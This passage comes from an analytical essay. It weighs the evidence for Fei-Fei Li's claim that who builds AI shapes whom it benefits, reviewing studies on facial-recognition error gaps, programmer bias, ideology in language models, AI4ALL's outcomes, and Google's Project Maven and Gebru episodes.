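That same month, Semafor reported Li's complaint that universities and the public sector are "priced out" of AI. According to Stanford HAI's summary, she wants greater investment in both so that they can take part in AI's advances and benefit from them. Li now works for AMD, which sells the kind of chips such money would buy, but she was campaigning for public computing power well before AMD hired her.

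The complaint is serious for the institute because its founders had assumed the opposite. According to the 2018 announcement, AI differs from nuclear energy and biotechnology in having "a relatively low barrier to entry". If AI was cheap to build, a university could hope to change it by putting philosophers and doctors in the same laboratory as engineers. In November 2026 the institute awarded $3.5 million to seven such teams, an average of $500,000 each. The same week, its AI Index reported that investment in AI had passed $1 trillion.

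Half a million dollars can still pay for a good study of how AI affects patients or courts, but not for training a leading model, so the institute's scholars will mostly be studying systems that other people built. The same goes for an AI4ALL graduate who chooses a university laboratory over a company. The 2018 announcement cited the Large Hadron Collider, the Hubble telescope and the human genome as examples of great university science, to show the value of academic freedom. Governments paid most of the cost of all three, so they also offer a precedent for what Li now wants.

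## Does the evidence show that who builds AI changes whom it benefits?

Li's argument depends on four claims that need separate evidence: that AI systems serve some groups worse than others, that builders' backgrounds are part of the reason, that programs like AI4ALL change who the builders are, and that builders have enough power for this change to affect whom AI benefits. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the other three.

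### Unequal errors

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that labeled faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs had few dark-skinned women. They made up 4.4 percent of the people in one collection that the US government had meant to be geographically diverse. So Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. The table gives the error rates in percent.

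| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ (China) | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Poor photographs don't explain the gap. On the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality, Microsoft's product made mistakes only with darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8 percent of them.

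These numbers are from the spring of 2017 and are out of date. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. By then the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4 percent at Face++ and 17 percent at IBM. Amazon's product, which was not in the first test, had an error rate of 31 percent. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender labels.

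*Gender Shades* measured products without studying the people who made them, and the companies didn't disclose their training data, so the study can't show that a narrow team caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++, a Chinese product, because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each tend to do better on their own populations. Their sample included no Asian parliament, so they couldn't check this. But Face++ did best on darker-skinned men and about as badly as IBM's product on darker-skinned women, which is hard to explain by the makeup of the company's staff.

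The quick repair suggests that a company can fix such errors without first changing its workforce. Microsoft can't have replaced many of its engineers in a little over a year. It had a published list of its errors and a good reason to fix them.

But it matters who thought of making the list. Buolamwini, who is Black, had found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. Gebru, who is also Black, had earned her doctorate in Li's lab. Any competent researcher could have run their test, yet they knew of no earlier test that examined skin type and gender together. The case is a good example of what Li has in mind, though one case can't show how often personal experience leads researchers to a question that others miss.

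### An experiment with 400 programmers

The best way to find out whether builders' backgrounds matter is to have many people build the same thing. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this with about 400 machine learning engineers in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). Most were in a university boot camp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's math scores from the kind of information found in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

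The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group got representative training data, and the other three got data with a realistic flaw. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) trial registration describes this flaw as a selection bias against women. Of the three groups with flawed data, one got no help, one got a reminder that data can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting the problem. The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy. To measure bias, they gave the finished programs pairs of applicants who differed only in gender.

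Flawed data caused most of the bias. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more hours and responding more to incentives. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs, or that engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers did. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a builder's identity affects the product.

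They did find that engineers from the same demographic group, particularly men, tended to make the same mistakes. This gives a mixed team an advantage when its predictions are averaged. Suppose an applicant's true score is 250. If two men's programs predict 270 and 266, their average is 18 points too high. If a woman's program predicts 234, averaging it with the 270 gives 252, which is only 2 points too high. In general, if two programs' errors have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, averaging multiplies the spread by √((1 + *r*)/2). Averaging therefore shrinks the spread by about 29 percent when the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but not at all when they are identical (*r* = 1).

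Averaging only cancels mistakes that differ between programs, though. If the flawed data leads both programs to score women 15 points too low, their average is also 15 points too low. So a mixed team can be more accurate without being any fairer to women. Cowgill and colleagues also combined the work of people who had programmed separately, which is not how most teams work.

VentureBeat first ran its story on this result under a headline saying that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected both the headline and the text. The revised story says that individuals in every group were about equally biased.

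Two limits of the experiment favor Li's argument. Only about 5 percent of the engineers, or around 20 people, were Black or Latino, too few to support firm conclusions about them. More importantly, the researchers, not the engineers, chose the problem, the data and the test, and Li argues that builders' values enter AI largely through those choices.

*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing such choices. In the study, 27 pairs of software students ranked 24 features for a bank's loan-approval AI. Eight of the features promoted fairness and eight threatened it, for example by flagging applicants from poor neighborhoods for extra scrutiny. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member rejected an average of 5.23 of the features that threatened fairness, against 4.29 for the other pairs. But they gave top priority to fewer of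 the features that promoted fairness, 1.69 against 2.21.

The researchers considered the sample too small for statistical tests. They decided to divide the pairs by sexual orientation only after collecting the data, because this produced fairly even groups. The paper's title expresses much more certainty than these numbers justify.

For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at one software company. Interviewees said that diverse colleagues helped to spot bias and brought more empathy to the work. They were well placed to notice this, but the study did not measure whether their products were less biased.

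### Whose values end up in a chatbot?

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gives its makers more room to express values than a program that predicts math scores. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favorably it portrayed the person. This avoids asking a model for its opinions directly, which gives inconsistent answers.

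The models differed by region in mostly predictable ways. American models prompted in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians than Chinese models prompted in Chinese. Models from the same country also differed. Google's model favored figures associated with progressive values, while the model from Elon Musk's company xAI favored those associated with national sovereignty.

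All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the "creators" in the title are companies and regions. Google and xAI hire from largely the same pool of engineers, so their leaders' aims seem a more likely explanation than the gender or ethnicity of their staff. This is a guess, since Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, identified an influence on models' answers from outside the companies that build them. They found text matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents of a public training collection, 1.64 percent of its Chinese-language portion. When they further trained a small open model on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers about China's government were more favorable than before almost 80 percent of the time. Commercial models, including American ones,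 also give more favorable answers about China's institutions in Chinese than in English.

The opinions came from the training data, so nobody at an American company had to intend them. The builders used text that was plentiful and easy to get, and the Chinese state had supplied a good deal of it. A more diverse staff, especially one with more Chinese speakers, might have noticed sooner.

Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and here the raters' backgrounds do affect the result. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals'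 ratings differed from those trained on conservatives' by 5 points on emotional awareness.

The engineers' technical choices had larger effects. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity 53 percent more than taking the majority vote. A company can bring in more perspectives by recruiting a wider range of raters, without hiring new engineers, but it loses much of what those raters add if it then trains only on the majority's view.

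### AI4ALL's results

In the pilot camp's own evaluation, Vachovsky and colleagues surveyed the girls and found statistically significant gains in technical knowledge, interest in AI careers and confidence. But a 15-year-old's enthusiasm at the end of two weeks at Stanford is weak evidence of what she will do at 25, and the evaluation had no comparison group of similar girls who did not attend.

By September 2020, 85 percent of the program's graduates had declared a computer science major or intended to, according to Stanford HAI. Many of these were still plans, because even the first class had only just reached the middle of college. The larger problem is self-selection. The girls had volunteered to spend part of their summer on AI, and the organizers then picked the most promising from far more applicants than they had places for. The 85 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many chose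 computer science because of the camp. The camp changed the plans of five in 100 girls if 80 would have majored in computer science anyway, but 45 if only 40 would have.

AI4ALL's later figures have the same weakness. Its report *From Access to Advancement* (2026), which covers July 2024 to December 2025, counts 3,092 applications to Ignite and 1,504 acceptances. Of the students, 59 percent were women or nonbinary and 55 percent were Black, Latino or Indigenous. A quarter were in both groups, so about one in nine was in neither. The share of students who completed their project rose from 38.3 percent in fall 2024 to 72.9 percent in summer 2025, after AI4ALL improved its onboarding.

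Of the 233 alumni who answered a survey, 152 (65 percent) had secured internships after the program, though people with good news may be more likely to reply. AI4ALL also advertises that its graduates "get hired at 2x national rate", comparing the 68 percent of polled alumni who got a tech internship or a full-time job with the 30 percent of recent college graduates in general who got jobs in their fields. Internships are easier to get than permanent jobs, and computer science students are not typical graduates, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about Ignite.

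AI4ALL could estimate the effect of its Ignite program far better by using information it probably already has. In 2025 it put 604 applicants on a waitlist, and its chief executive, Bo Young Lee, wrote that those left out that fall were as motivated and ready as the students it admitted. If so, they are an excellent comparison group, and AI4ALL could ask both groups two years later whether they work in AI. Filling some places by lottery would give a better estimate still.

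Even a successful program would take a long time to change the makeup of the field as a whole. In 2023 the AI Index reported that women earned 21.3 percent of new AI doctorates in North America in 2021, up 3.2 percentage points from 2011. At that rate they would reach half in about 90 years. The camps are not responsible for these figures, because a girl who entered tenth grade in 2015 would be unlikely to finish a doctorate before about 2027. Some alumni have reached industry sooner, including Aarzu Gupta, who attended the Stanford camp in 2017 and is now a machine learning engineer at Apple.

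### Power inside the company

Builders with better values also need the authority to act on them. Google employees tested their authority in 2018, when more than 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. On June 1 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

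Li was then at Google Cloud, the division involved, and in September 2017 she had emailed colleagues about how to announce the contract. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote, warning that the press would seize on anything that looked like weaponized AI. She also wanted to protect the positive image Google Cloud had built by talking about humanistic AI. *The New York Times* published the emails two days before Google backed down. Li told the paper that working to weaponize AI was deeply against her principles. The emails were about publicity, and she may not have had the final say on the contract. But she did not object to it in them, although she was a senior builder who already believed in humane AI.

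There were many protesters, and Google could not easily replace them. That gave them power few individual engineers have, whatever their background. But their victory was temporary, since Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

Gebru had the background, expertise and senior job that Li's argument calls for, but her experience at Google shows how little one person can do. She was co-leading its Ethical AI team in December 2020 when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She objected and was soon out of the company. Google called this a resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

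Meredith Whittaker, who helped organize the Maven protest, wrote *Discriminating Systems* with Sarah Myers West and Kate Crawford. The AI Now Institute published it in April 2019, when women made up 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google. The report links a narrow workforce to biased systems, as Li does. But it argues that decades of work on the "pipeline" from school to industry have not solved the problem, because training more newcomers does not change harassment, unfair pay or the distribution of power, and so people leave or stay without much influence. The report recommends that companies publish what they pay, report on harassment and change how they hire and promote.

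AI4ALL's own survey gives this some support. Among respondents, who had all been through the same program, 49 percent of Black, Latina and Indigenous women and nonbinary students found internships, compared with 81 percent of students outside all the groups the survey singles out. The groups are small, with 233 people split four ways, and they may have differed in experience or in the colleges they attended. Still, the 32-point gap suggests that something besides training is holding students back.

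AI4ALL's supporters can reasonably reply that a company can't promote women it never hired, and that the Maven letter worked because thousands of people inside Google could sign it. The programs also teach more than code. Students at the Princeton camp learned about technology policy and ethics, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. One Ignite team, trying to detect Parkinson's disease from people's voices, spent extra time looking for a dataset with enough variety. If flawed data causes most bias, as it did in Cowgill's experiment, the habit of looking for better data is valuable whatever the builder's background.

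The reply is weaker on what happens after graduates are hired. AI4ALL planned to pilot a mentoring program for early-career alumni in 2026, which may help them stay and advance. The program can't change how employers distribute pay or authority. AI4ALL is also badly placed to demand such changes, because Google is among the top employers of its alumni and Google's charitable arm gave it $2 million in 2025.
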